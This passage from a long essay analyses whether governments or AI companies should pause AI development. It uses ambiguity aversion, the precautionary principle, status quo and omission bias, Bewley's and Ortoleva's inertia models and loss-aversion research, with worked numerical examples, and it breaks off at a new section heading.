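- Sometimes each government would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and would otherwise race.
- Sometimes the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it.

A government deciding whether to pause would have to know which of these situations it was in, which depends partly on how much its rival fears catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest, though they think the conditions for one are still limited. Their model also assumes that a pause can fail only through the rival's actions, which favors pausing.

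A rival could also benefit from theft. Christiano argues in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being developed, and American companies would then be unable to slow down even if their own models were clearly going wrong.

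Enforcement is uncertain too. China might refuse to pause, or might agree and then secretly break the agreement, as Scott Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes several ways to check compliance, which the two countries could use separately or together. But the scenario that combines them begins after a "warning shot", meaning an AI accident bad enough to alarm both governments, and nobody can say whether such an accident will happen in time, or at all.

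Even a pause that everybody observed might achieve little. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment researchers need capable models to study, as Amodei does about 2023. This argument is weaker in 2026, since researchers would keep today's far more capable models, but even those may not be enough. Christiano thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under control, and he says the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves. If that is right, a pause that stopped those systems from improving might also delay the solution.

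### Unilateral and conditional pauses

Uncertainty about rivals was central to a dispute in autumn 2026 over whether one company should stop alone. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sorts the options into two plans. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Plan C is for a world in which nobody can stop the race. The companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as they can, then take a surgical pause together and use their lead to do alignment research with the help of nearly superintelligent AI.

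Alexander prefers Plan A and argues against a third position, which he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). It holds that a company, employee or country that takes the danger seriously must stop even if everyone else continues. He objects that this ruins the chances of Plan C and adds little or nothing to the chances of Plan A.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied three days later that there are better versions of a unilateral pause. A leading company could announce that it had stopped capabilities research, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. If others did not pause in response, the company would resume training, having lost some of its lead but still able to compete.

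They also disagree about which promise is easier to get. Irving doubts that it is easier to persuade a company to promise a pause on condition that others join in, because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about how its competitors would respond, which companies seldom do. His own proposal has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the company would still have to decide at some point that nobody was going to follow.

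Others question whether Plan C is any more predictable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C but expects reasonable forms to help it on balance, while admitting that even the direction of the effect is unclear. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up. In a later reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree on the pause that Plan C needs. The lead they planned to use could also be tiny, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's to be under a month. People who continue now and intend to pause later therefore face much the same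 unknowns as people who want to pause now.

### Version two of the example

The pause in version two is worth 92 if it works and 32 if it fails, and *q*, the chance of failure, can reach 0.4. The lowest expected value of pausing is therefore 68, while that of continuing is still 70. The worst-case rule now favours continuing, although the midpoint values are the same as in version one.

Continuing is also better under the less extreme models. With weight *w* on the worst case, continuing is worth 98 − 28*w* and pausing 92 − 24*w*, so continuing is better whatever the weight. The strongly averse function −*x*^(−3) was just averse enough to favor pausing in version one. Here, if each probability is equally likely to be at either end of its range, that function makes continuing equivalent to a sure 79.5 and pausing to a sure 76.5. Ambiguity lowers the value of both options by similar amounts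 and leaves their order unchanged.

This result depends largely on the ends chosen for the two ranges, so it doesn't show that ambiguity aversion favours continuing in general. The worst-case rule favours continuing by only 2 points, and that margin disappears if *p*, the chance of catastrophe, could be 0.32. If the range for *p* includes Christiano's three-year figure, continuing could be worth as little as 50, and the rule favours pausing unless *q* could exceed 0.7.

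The rule also ignores any connection between the two unknowns. Suppose that *p* and *q* rise together, perhaps because fierce competition makes AI development more careless and a pause harder to maintain. If they move in step from the bottom of their ranges to the top, continuing is better throughout, by 6 points at the bottom and 2 at the top. But if *q* is low whenever *p* is high, pausing wins by 92 to 70 in the cases that cautious people worry about. The worst-case rule gives the same recommendation in both situations because it uses each option's lowest value separately.

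A conditional pause like Irving's changes the calculation much more than a change of attitude would. Suppose that when others don't follow, the company notices and resumes, and the result is 5 points worse than if it had never paused. With *p* at 0.30, a failed pause is then worth 65 instead of 32. The worst-case rule favours this pause as long as the chance of failure can't exceed about 81 per cent, compared with about 37 per cent for a pause that the company can't reverse. Alexander could reply that 5 points greatly understates the harm from losing a lead. If the loss is 20 points, which might well be the case for a company with less than a month's lead, the limit falls to about 52 per cent.

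### Why only one option may seem ambiguous

Two older lines of research may explain why people so often apply caution to only one option, even if both have unknown odds.

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, compared bets on people's own judgement with chance bets that the participants considered equally likely to win. Participants who knew about football but not politics, or the reverse, preferred betting on the subject they knew to betting on chance, but preferred chance to betting on the other subject. Ambiguity aversion alone would not produce this pattern, since the odds of a football result are vaguer than those of a lottery even for an expert. People seem willing to accept vague odds where they feel competent. Heath and Tversky suggest this is because an expert can take credit for a win, while someone who bets in ignorance gets the blame for a loss.

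Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, found that the feeling of ignorance depends on comparison. They asked students how much they would pay for a bet on the colour of a ball, with a $100 prize. Students who considered both of Ellsberg's urns offered about $24 on average for the one with a known mix of colours and $15 for the one with an unknown mix. Students who considered only one urn offered about $18, whichever it was. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, later found that the gap shrinks without a comparison but does not disappear.

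Neither line of research concerned AI, but both are easy to apply to it. An engineer who has trained several generations of models may feel able to judge the next one but unable to predict how a treaty with China would turn out. An arms-control specialist might feel the opposite. Field found that the experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. That fits this account, but it also fits others, and Field did not ask how competent anyone felt.

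The effect on the decision can be large. In the table, an option has its lowest value if it seems ambiguous and its midpoint value if it does not.

| What seems ambiguous | Continuing | Pausing | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only continuing | 70 | 80 | Pause |
| Only pausing | 84 | 68 | Continue |
| Both | 70 | 68 | Continue, narrowly |

The engineer and the specialist could agree about every midpoint and be equally averse to ambiguity, and still reach opposite conclusions.

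### The precautionary principle

Supporters of a pause could appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something that might be dangerous. One way to make the principle precise is to read it as the worst-case rule.

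The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out both acting and not acting, because they forbid any grave risk and regulation creates risks of its own. He thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Two writers in the AI debate could both cite the precautionary principle and reach opposite conclusions. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause would drive away the investment behind AI progress. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little.

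Sunstein's objection works against a ban on every grave risk, but less well against the worst-case rule, which compares options rather than vetoing them. In version two, both options can end very badly, and the rule still favors one, by 70 to 68. Sunstein accepts a form of worst-case reasoning for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. But a 2-point margin between invented numbers gives hardly any guidance, and the rule can still mislead anyone who leaves out one option's risks.

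Another reply, from Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), is to restrict where the principle applies. Borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner reserves worst-case reasoning for decisions in which reliable probabilities are missing, the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, people care little about gains above that minimum, and the alternatives could turn out unacceptably. A sure pause worth 80 might qualify, at least for people who don't mind waiting for the benefits of AI. The pause in version two does not, because it could end at 32.

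For the principle to support a pause, someone must first show that the worst outcome of a pause would be tolerable. Grace believes it would be, and wolajacy believes it wouldn't. They disagree about the consequences of a pause, so appealing to caution can't settle the question.

### Ambiguity about the difference one makes

Someone who cares about the difference they themselves make could see that both options are ambiguous and still treat only one as ambiguous. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines this difference as how much better the outcome is if a person acts than if they do nothing. The paper distinguishes aversion to ambiguity about the total value of the world from aversion to ambiguity about one's own difference, which it calls difference-making ambiguity aversion.

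Doing nothing makes zero difference by definition, however uncertain the future is. If continued development is the default, a government that lets it continue makes no difference in this sense, even though catastrophe might follow, so only a pause seems ambiguous. The reverse holds if a pause is already in force, because resuming development is then the departure from the default.

For the running example, the table gives the range of the expected value of departing from the default minus the expected value of the default, with both calculated under the same probabilities.

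| Default | Departure | Version one | Version two | Worst-case rule applied to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Pausing | −18 to +10 | −30 to +22 | Continue |
| Pausing | Continuing | −10 to +18 | −22 to +30 | Keep pausing |

Every range extends below zero, so a person who applies the worst-case rule to the difference between the options would keep the default each time. In version one, if they applied the rule to total value instead, they would pause whatever the default was.

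Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude isn't pure benevolence, because it can lead a group of well-meaning people to a result that is certainly worse. In their example, two people bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn, one on black and the other on red, and each chooses between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown urn. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them must win, so together they are sure to save more lives than if both choose the known urn. But each considers only their own bet and chooses the known urn to avoid the unknown odds.

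AI companies could end up in a similar position. A company deciding alone whether to pause can't tell how much good pausing would do, largely because it doesn't know whether others would pause too. If every company continues for this reason, they forgo a joint pause, which would have removed that unknown. Unlike the two bettors, they could not be certain that acting together would lead to a better result, since a joint pause could fail in other ways.

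The argument also requires "doing nothing" to have a clear meaning, which Greaves and colleagues grant only for the sake of argument. For a legislature, it might mean passing no law, so that development continues, while for an AI company's staff it could mean not starting the next training run. If there is no reason to favor one meaning over the other, a preference that depends on which one is chosen is hard to defend as concern for how the future goes.

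Applying the worst-case rule to the difference has the same effect as requiring a departure to be better than the default under every admissible probability. Economists call this requirement the inertia rule, and they proposed it without appealing to a desire to make a difference.

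## Status quo bias and the inertia rule

The inertia rule favours a default only when probabilities are unknown. In experiments, people also favour an existing option when they know the odds, so ambiguity can't be the only reason defaults last. Status quo bias is the wider tendency to favour an option because it is the existing state of affairs, beyond what its merits and the costs of changing justify. This definition excludes the many people who have a good reason to leave things as they are.

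### Reasons for staying put that are not status quo bias

The simplest reason to keep the existing option is that it is better. In the running example, continuing is worth 84 at the midpoint and pausing 80. Someone who continues because of those 4 points would also restart development if it had already stopped, so they are not favouring the status quo.

Switching costs can also justify keeping the status quo. If development has stopped and restarting it would subtract 5 points, perhaps because companies would have to rebuild their teams, continuing is worth only 79 and keeping the halt makes sense. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) add in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* that alternatives can be slow and expensive to investigate. A person who has forgotten why they made a decision might also reasonably assume they had a good reason rather than repeat the analysis.

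Habit means repeating a choice without thinking about the alternatives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich for lunch every working day for 26 years, then one day ordered chicken salad and ate that every working day afterwards. Status quo bias, unlike habit, can affect a decision a person faces for the first time.

Omission bias is the hardest of these to tell apart from status quo bias. It is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Keeping things as they are usually involves doing nothing, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser include both in their description of the status quo, "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision".

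### Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave different people the same options and changed only which one was already in place. Their participants were 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard, mostly first-year business students, who answered a questionnaire in class without payment.

In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited a large sum of money from a great-uncle and chooses between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the other versions, much of the inheritance is already invested in one of the four, and the student is told that the taxes and fees for changing it are insignificant. Each student saw only one version.

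| Investment | Chose it when it was the existing one | Chose it in the neutral version | Chose it when another was the existing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every investment was most popular when the student already had it. But the groups were small, with only 18 to 45 people in the first column, and the difference between the first and last columns was statistically significant only for municipal bonds. Other questions offered two to four options on topics such as a road-safety budget, a job offer and the colour of a car. In 46 of 66 cases, an option was most popular when it was the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular when it was an alternative to the status quo.

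Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers to estimate the size of the shift:

- share choosing an option when it is the existing one = 0.17 + 0.83 × its neutral share
- share choosing it when another option is the existing one = 0.83 × its neutral share

These results would occur if 17 per cent of people always kept the existing option and everyone else ignored the label. They would also occur if everyone slightly favoured the existing option. Unpopular options gain the most from being labelled as the existing one. An option that 10 per cent of people would choose in a neutral setting rises to about 25 per cent, while one that 90 per cent would choose rises only to about 92.

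In an election between two evenly matched candidates, a shift of this size would give the incumbent a win by 59 per cent to 41. If the formula held for AI, an evenly divided public would presumably favour an existing AI policy by the same margin. But the formula comes from students' answers to hypothetical problems, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser call even the election example a metaphor.

Some of their other questions involved choosing an amount, which is closer to choosing a speed for AI development. In one, students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. They learned that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version, and on average they gave it 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. The old figure influenced their choices, but raising it by 200,000 raised the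 average choice by only about 50,000. If the present pace of AI development has the same effect, people who start from today's speed will favour faster development than people who start from a halt, and both groups will choose a speed between the two.

Another question measured the bias in rent. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, better-placed one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Those in the older building would pay about 10 per cent of the rent, on average, to be in the newer one. Those already in the newer building wanted a rent reduction of about 22 per cent to leave it, even though both groups were valuing the same difference.

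The students also became attached to their own earlier choices. In one exercise they leased aircraft for an airline in each of two years and could change the fleet between years at no cost. In the clearest version, 87 per cent of students who began with a good economic forecast leased a large fleet. Among those who began with a bad forecast and received the good one in the second year, only 66 per cent did. However, two of the four versions showed no statistically significant effect.

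When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the results, most students accepted that people in general behave this way but doubted that they did themselves. Telling policymakers about the bias may therefore do little to remove it.

### The replication

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with American online workers, 311 in the first round and 316 in the second. They calculated that the original study had, on average, a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as the ones it reported, so its results needed checking.

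The bias appeared again in three of the four questions. It was strongest for the road-safety budget, where in the first round the odds of choosing an option were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was the existing policy as when it was an alternative. The effect was smaller for jobs and smaller still for investments, where several of the differences were not statistically significant. The bias mostly disappeared for car colour, although the original study had found it for all four colours.

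Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car is different because changing the colour takes one word to the dealer and the buyer knows what they will get. In the other questions, participants could imagine costs and uncertainties that the text doesn't mention, such as the trouble of moving house for a new job. They might also assume that an existing public budget had survived other people's scrutiny. Xiao and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but if they are right, some of what the experiments measure is a sensible response to costs that participants read into the question.

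A decision to pause AI is much more like the safety budget than the car. It is a public decision with uncertain results, and changing course would be expensive. People would probably favor the existing policy strongly, but it would be hard to show how much of that preference was bias.

### The same problem outside the laboratory

Samuelson and Zeckhauser faced this difficulty in their studies of real decisions. Only about 3 per cent of Harvard employees changed their health plan in a given year, but this could mean that they liked their plans. To check, they compared long-standing employees with new ones of the same age, who had no existing plan to favour. In the oldest group, 50 per cent of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with about 25 per cent of new enrollees. In the youngest group, the figures were 27 and 6 per cent.

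Long-standing members also had doctors whom they might lose by changing plans, so this is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that let members keep choosing their doctors, 466 people moved to it from the standard plan almost at once. Many of them had apparently valued something that the rival plans didn't offer.

Members of the university teachers' pension scheme could change how they split their contributions between a bond fund and a share fund every year at no cost, but fewer than 2.5 per cent did so. Yet for most age groups, new members chose much the same split as old ones, so there was little sign that the old members would have chosen differently if they had started afresh.

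### Keeping the existing state and doing nothing

The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated status quo bias from omission bias in a 1992 experiment by changing which option required action. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarises the results.

| Situation | What people favoured |
|---|---|
| Keeping the existing state needs no action, and leaving it needs action | Keeping it |
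| Keeping the existing state needs action, and leaving it needs none | Leaving it |
| Both keeping and leaving it need action | Neither |
| Both options lead to something new, one through action and one through inaction | Inaction |

These results suggest that people who seem attached to the status quo mostly just prefer not to act. But Maurice Schweitzer found a preference for the status quo even when neither option allowed people to do nothing, and Baron and Ritov's own later experiments also found a status quo bias independent of omission bias. The two biases are probably separate effects, and most everyday decisions combine them.

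Omission bias can be large. In an earlier study by Ritov and Baron, participants imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 would save lives overall, but most participants wanted a vaccine much safer than that. Those who were reluctant to vaccinate would accept about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average, and some would accept none. The reluctance fell sharply when the researchers said the children killed by the vaccine were the same ones the flu would have killed.

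The pause raises a similar problem. If it delays an AI-designed treatment, the people who might die as a result are probably not the same people the pause would protect. Someone with a strong omission bias could reject a pause for that reason, even if they thought it would prevent more deaths than it caused.

Expected regret may explain part of this. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who ended the year with the same profit or loss, one after switching shares and the other after keeping them. When the other choice would have turned out better, about 68 per cent thought the investor who had done nothing would feel less bad. It made no difference whether the investors had gained or lost money overall. When the other choice would have turned out worse, a small majority thought the investor who had switched would feel better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

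If a government regards continued AI development as the status quo, omission bias and status quo bias both favour continuing. The government can let companies carry on by doing nothing, while a pause needs a law. An AI company, however, has to act to keep development going. If its managers see training new models as acting and stopping as not acting, omission bias favours a pause while status quo bias favours training the next model. None of these experiments was about AI, so it is unclear which bias would be stronger.

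### Bewley's theory

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory in 1986 in which defaults matter for a different reason. A person who doesn't know the probabilities may be unable to say which of two options is better. Using the same notation as the worst-case rule, with *C* for the set of admissible probability assignments, the theory ranks options as follows:

*f* is better than *g* if and only if E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] > E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] for every *P* in *C*

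If *f* has the higher expected value under some admissible probabilities and *g* under others, the person has no preference between them. Economists call a ranking with such gaps incomplete. Bewley adds a separate assumption, inertia, which says that the person doesn't switch from the default to an alternative when there is a gap between the two. The ranking and this assumption together give the inertia rule.

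In the running example, continuing is worth 70 to 98, while pausing is worth a certain 80 in version one and 68 to 92 in version two. Neither option is better under all admissible probabilities, provided that in version two any admissible value of *p*, the chance of catastrophe, can be combined with any admissible value of *q*, the chance that the pause fails.

| Default | Inertia rule, both versions | Worst-case rule, version one | Worst-case rule, version two |
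|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Continue | Pause | Continue |
| A halt | Stay halted | Pause | Continue |

If two people agree on every number in the example and follow the inertia rule, but start from different defaults, one will continue while the other stays halted. The worst-case rule ranks any two options, so it needs no default and gives both people the same answer.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent, because an indifferent person would switch for a tiny improvement. Under Bewley's theory, raising the value of the sure pause from 80 to 85 changes nothing, because continuing would still be better at the low end of the range for *p*. A person whose default is continuing will pause only if the pause is worth more than 98, and one whose default is a halt will restart only if it is worth less than 70, so both keep their default at any value in between.

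The default also determines which estimates matter. In version one, someone whose default is continuing will pause only if the lowest admissible estimate of *p* rises above 0.20, so one credible optimist is enough to keep development going. Someone whose default is a halt will restart only if the highest admissible estimate falls below 0.20, so one credible pessimist is enough to keep the halt in place. In version two, where the pause may fail, the lowest estimate must exceed 0.32 for the first person to pause, and the highest must be below 0.08 for the second to restart. Someone who accepts both Yann LeCun's estimate of almost zero and Roman Yampolskiy's of 99 per cent as admissible will keep whichever default they start with.

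Under the inertia rule, a person may leave the default even when the two options' ranges overlap, because the rule compares the options under the same probabilities each time. If *p* and *q* rise in step, for instance, continuing is better throughout. A person whose default was a halt would then restart, even though the two ranges overlap almost completely. Research into how the two dangers are connected might therefore change a decision that narrower estimates of each danger would not change.

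In *Market Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, Bewley uses the theory to explain why people are reluctant to take new risks they can't evaluate, and argues that the reluctance grows when they have to take the risks together. A joint pause would be an example. Suppose that in version one, one government puts *p* between 0.22 and 0.40 and wants to pause, since continuing is worth at most 78 to it. A second government puts *p* between 0.10 and 0.30 and keeps its default, which is to continue. If a pause needs both to agree, there won't be one, and adding more governments can only make agreement harder. If a treaty already imposed a halt and members could end it only by unanimous consent, the halt would last for the same reason.

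### How well the rule fits behaviour

The inertia rule can't account for all status quo bias, because when the odds are known, it amounts to choosing the option with the higher expected value. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question stated the chances that each company's shares would rise or fall, and students still favoured the investment they already had. Loss aversion doesn't depend on unknown odds, so it could produce this bias.

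Other experiments test the link with ambiguity more directly. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) cites one in which researchers gave people a bet like Ellsberg's and then offered to exchange it for another. People tended to keep the bet they had, even when its odds were unknown and the other bet's odds were known. In that setting, the preference for the default was stronger than the usual preference for known odds, which made people appear to like ambiguity.

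This result suggests that a person who dislikes ambiguity could still prefer to continue AI development if they see continuing as the default. But the bets were small and personal, so the result is only weak evidence about whether ambiguity aversion or status quo bias would be stronger when the stakes are much higher.

*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* also reports a bias when only one of the two options was ambiguous, whether that was the existing option or the alternative. The inertia rule can keep a default in such cases, as version one shows, but the paper concludes that neither Bewley's model nor loss aversion predicts its findings. It proposes that people stick with what they have when the alternative is a very different kind of thing. A halt and a race to build better models are very different, so this explanation would also predict a strong pull towards the default in the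 AI decision.

### Ortoleva's model

Bewley's theory doesn't determine which alternative to choose when two are better than the default under every admissible probability but neither is better than the other under all of them. It also doesn't determine a choice when there is no default. Ortoleva's model, published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2010, covers both cases by combining the inertia rule with a way of ranking all the options.

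Ortoleva starts from status quo bias itself, whereas Bewley starts from an incomplete ranking and adds inertia. Ortoleva's main axiom is that if a person would give up *f* for *g*, or likes *g* at least as much as *f* when there is no default, then they strictly prefer *g* to *f* once *g* is the default. Under another axiom, a person who prefers two options to the default ranks those two as they would if there were no default. In Ortoleva's example, a person whose default is to eat pet food will choose between a French and an Italian restaurant just as they would without that default.

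He proves that people who satisfy these axioms, and some more technical ones, choose as if they had a set of admissible probabilities and would leave the default only for an option that is at least as good under all of them and better under some. In the version of the model closest to the worst-case rule, they have two sets, one inside the other, and use the larger set to decide whether to leave the default. They apply the worst-case rule to the smaller set when choosing between options that beat the default, or when there is no default.

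Suppose the larger set in version one allows values of *p* from 0.02 to 0.30 and the smaller set allows values from 0.06 to 0.26. Suppose there is also a third option, a light form of pacing that removes a tenth of the chance of catastrophe but loses a tenth of a point because benefits are delayed. This option is worth 99.9 − 90*p*.

| Option | Lowest value in the smaller set | Advantage over continuing in the larger set |
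|---|---|---|
| Continuing | 74 | none |
| Light pacing | 76.5 | +0.1 to +2.9 |
| Pausing | 80 | −18 to +10 |

With no default, this person pauses, because pausing has the highest minimum value, 80. If continuing is the default, they rule out a pause, since it would be worse than continuing if *p* turned out to be low. Light pacing passes the test, so they choose it. If pausing is the default, they stay paused, because each of the other options might be worth less than 80.

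The default can therefore affect the decision even when the person abandons it. Someone who supports a modest slowdown might have wanted a full pause if nobody had started building advanced AI yet. The example shows how demanding the test is. If light pacing meant losing just a quarter of a point, it would be slightly worse than continuing at the lowest value of *p*, so the person would make no change.

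Ortoleva shows that when the default is a sure thing, like the halt in version one, people become more averse to ambiguous options than they would be without a default. When the default is ambiguous, like continued development, the effect is mixed, and people may prefer some ambiguous options to sure ones. This matches the experiment in which people kept their ambiguous bets.

### The unexplained default

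The obvious objection to the inertia rule is that it takes the default as given, and neither Bewley's nor Ortoleva's model includes a way to identify it. Anyone who persuaded a government that a halt was the default would win the argument for one without any evidence about AI.

One defence of the inertia rule is that a person with an incomplete ranking needs some rule to stop them from switching back and forth to no purpose. Imagine a government that has halted development under a well-organised agreement worth 80. It can't rank this against continuing, and it restarts development. Later it stops again, but under a weaker agreement worth only 75, which it couldn't rank against continuing either. Neither step looked like a mistake, yet the government is certain to be 5 points worse off than when it began. The inertia rule would have kept it from restarting. This is a good reason to treat whatever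 is in place at the time as the default, but it doesn't help people who disagree about what is in place.

Ortoleva accepts that his model doesn't explain where defaults come from. He argues that a theory of that would have to follow decisions over time, and that it would be better to develop it for reference points in general. With status quo bias, he thinks, an observer can usually see the default. An employee's current pension plan, for example, is on record. The default is harder to identify for AI, because the existing state of affairs could be either today's systems or today's rate of progress.

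## Loss aversion and the choice of reference point

Loss aversion could explain why the students in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's study tended to keep the investments they had inherited. Moving money from bonds to shares trades some safety for a higher expected profit, and moving it back does the reverse. Someone who gives more weight to losses than to gains could reject both moves. Loss aversion could affect the choice between pausing and continuing AI development in the same way, but which policy it favours depends on what people count as a loss.

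### The value function

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory, the best-known account of loss aversion, in 1979. They meant it to describe how people choose, not how they should choose. In ordinary expected-value calculations, the value of an outcome depends on how well off a person ends up, whereas in prospect theory people value each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. In most experiments, the reference point is the money they had at the start.

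Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of a change *x* as

*v*(*x*) = *x*^*α* if *x* is a gain

*v*(*x*) = −*λ*(−*x*)^*α* if *x* is a loss

The coefficient *λ* measures loss aversion. If it is 2, a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. If it is below 1, the person is "loss tolerant" and gives gains more weight. The exponent *α* is usually below 1, so each additional dollar matters less the further a person already is from the reference point. The difference between losing $10 and losing $20 feels larger than the difference between losing $1,010 and losing $1,020. This is called diminishing sensitivity, and it applies to gains as well.

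The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these quantities from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25. To accept a coin toss that could lose them $100, the median student wanted a possible win of $202. The median estimates were 2.25 for *λ* and 0.88 for *α*, and economists still often use them as standard values.

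### Loss aversion and risk aversion

Someone who turns down an even bet to win or lose $100 might be loss averse or might just dislike risk. Two of Tversky and Kahneman's questions separate these explanations. In the first, students compared a coin toss that would lose them $20 or win them $50 with another that would lose them $50 or win them a larger prize. The median student wanted the larger prize to be $112, which is $62 more, to make up for a possible loss $30 bigger. The researchers then added $70 to every amount, so that nobody could lose anything. The median student now wanted a prize only $29 bigger to make up for a low outcome $30 worse.

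Risk aversion should matter in both versions, whereas loss aversion matters only when some outcome falls below the reference point. Most of the caution disappeared along with the losses. (In another pair of questions some of it remained, as the extra prize fell from about 2 dollars to 1.35 for each dollar at stake.)

People can be averse to risk and yet tolerant of losses. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, and 60 per cent accepted. Yet only 39 per cent preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90. Many people must therefore have been wary of risk when they could only gain, but willing to take a bet that loses money on average.

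The values in the running example already allow for an ordinary dislike of risk, so any loss aversion comes on top of it.

### How strong and how common loss aversion is

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of *λ* from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. It is therefore a fair summary of this literature that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains.

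The individual estimates vary widely. In the working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), the median is 1.69, lower than the mean, which a few very high estimates raise. About 94 per cent of the estimates are above 1. The paper also describes an earlier meta-analysis by Walasek and colleagues, who reanalysed the original data from 17 articles with a single model and got an average of only 1.31. Most of the evidence concerns money. Of the 185 studies Brown and his co-authors identified, 154 used money, two used health and one used the environment.

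In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) deny that losses generally have more effect than gains. In a Scientific American article, *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, Gal writes that price rises do not affect consumers' behaviour more than price cuts do, and that warning people about what they will lose is no more persuasive than telling them what they will gain. Gal and Rucker also think status quo bias explains some apparent loss aversion. A person who refuses a bet keeps their money by doing nothing, so the refusal may have little to do with how they weigh losses.

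The replies were mixed. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called the conclusion overstated but thought the overall message worthwhile. Critics had complained that researchers relied too much on students, so Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, answered with data from 17,720 people in five samples, including more than 3,000 millionaires. Every group was loss averse to some extent, but people with more knowledge and experience were less so. For instance, car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy were less loss averse about it, but not about comfort.

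In one test of loss aversion, people could accept or refuse coin tosses in which they would either win €6 or lose between €2 and €7. Most of the possible losses are smaller than the gain, which might make a €6 loss look large. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that Zeif and Yechiam got the same results in 2022 when they used the original format. But when they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, in five studies with 2,001 people, they found loss aversion only for larger losses, not for small amounts.

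The results of Chapman and his co-authors are harder to reconcile with the usual view that most people are loss averse. The researchers adapted each person's questions to that person's earlier answers, and included bets that only a loss-tolerant person would take. Between 47 and 57 per cent of people in their representative American samples were loss tolerant, compared with 16 to 32 per cent of students. Economists who predicted the results were almost exactly right about how many students would accept a bet to win $10 or lose $12, but they guessed that 30 per cent of the general population would accept it, when 60 per cent did.

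Loss aversion was also more common among people with high cognitive ability. If that holds for decisions about AI, experts and officials may be more loss averse than the public, and they would be wrong to assume that most voters are as loss averse as they are. But these bets were only a few dollars, and Zeif and Yechiam found loss aversion only for larger amounts. People who are willing to gamble $12 might be far more careful with their jobs or their lives.

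### Two reference points for the AI decision

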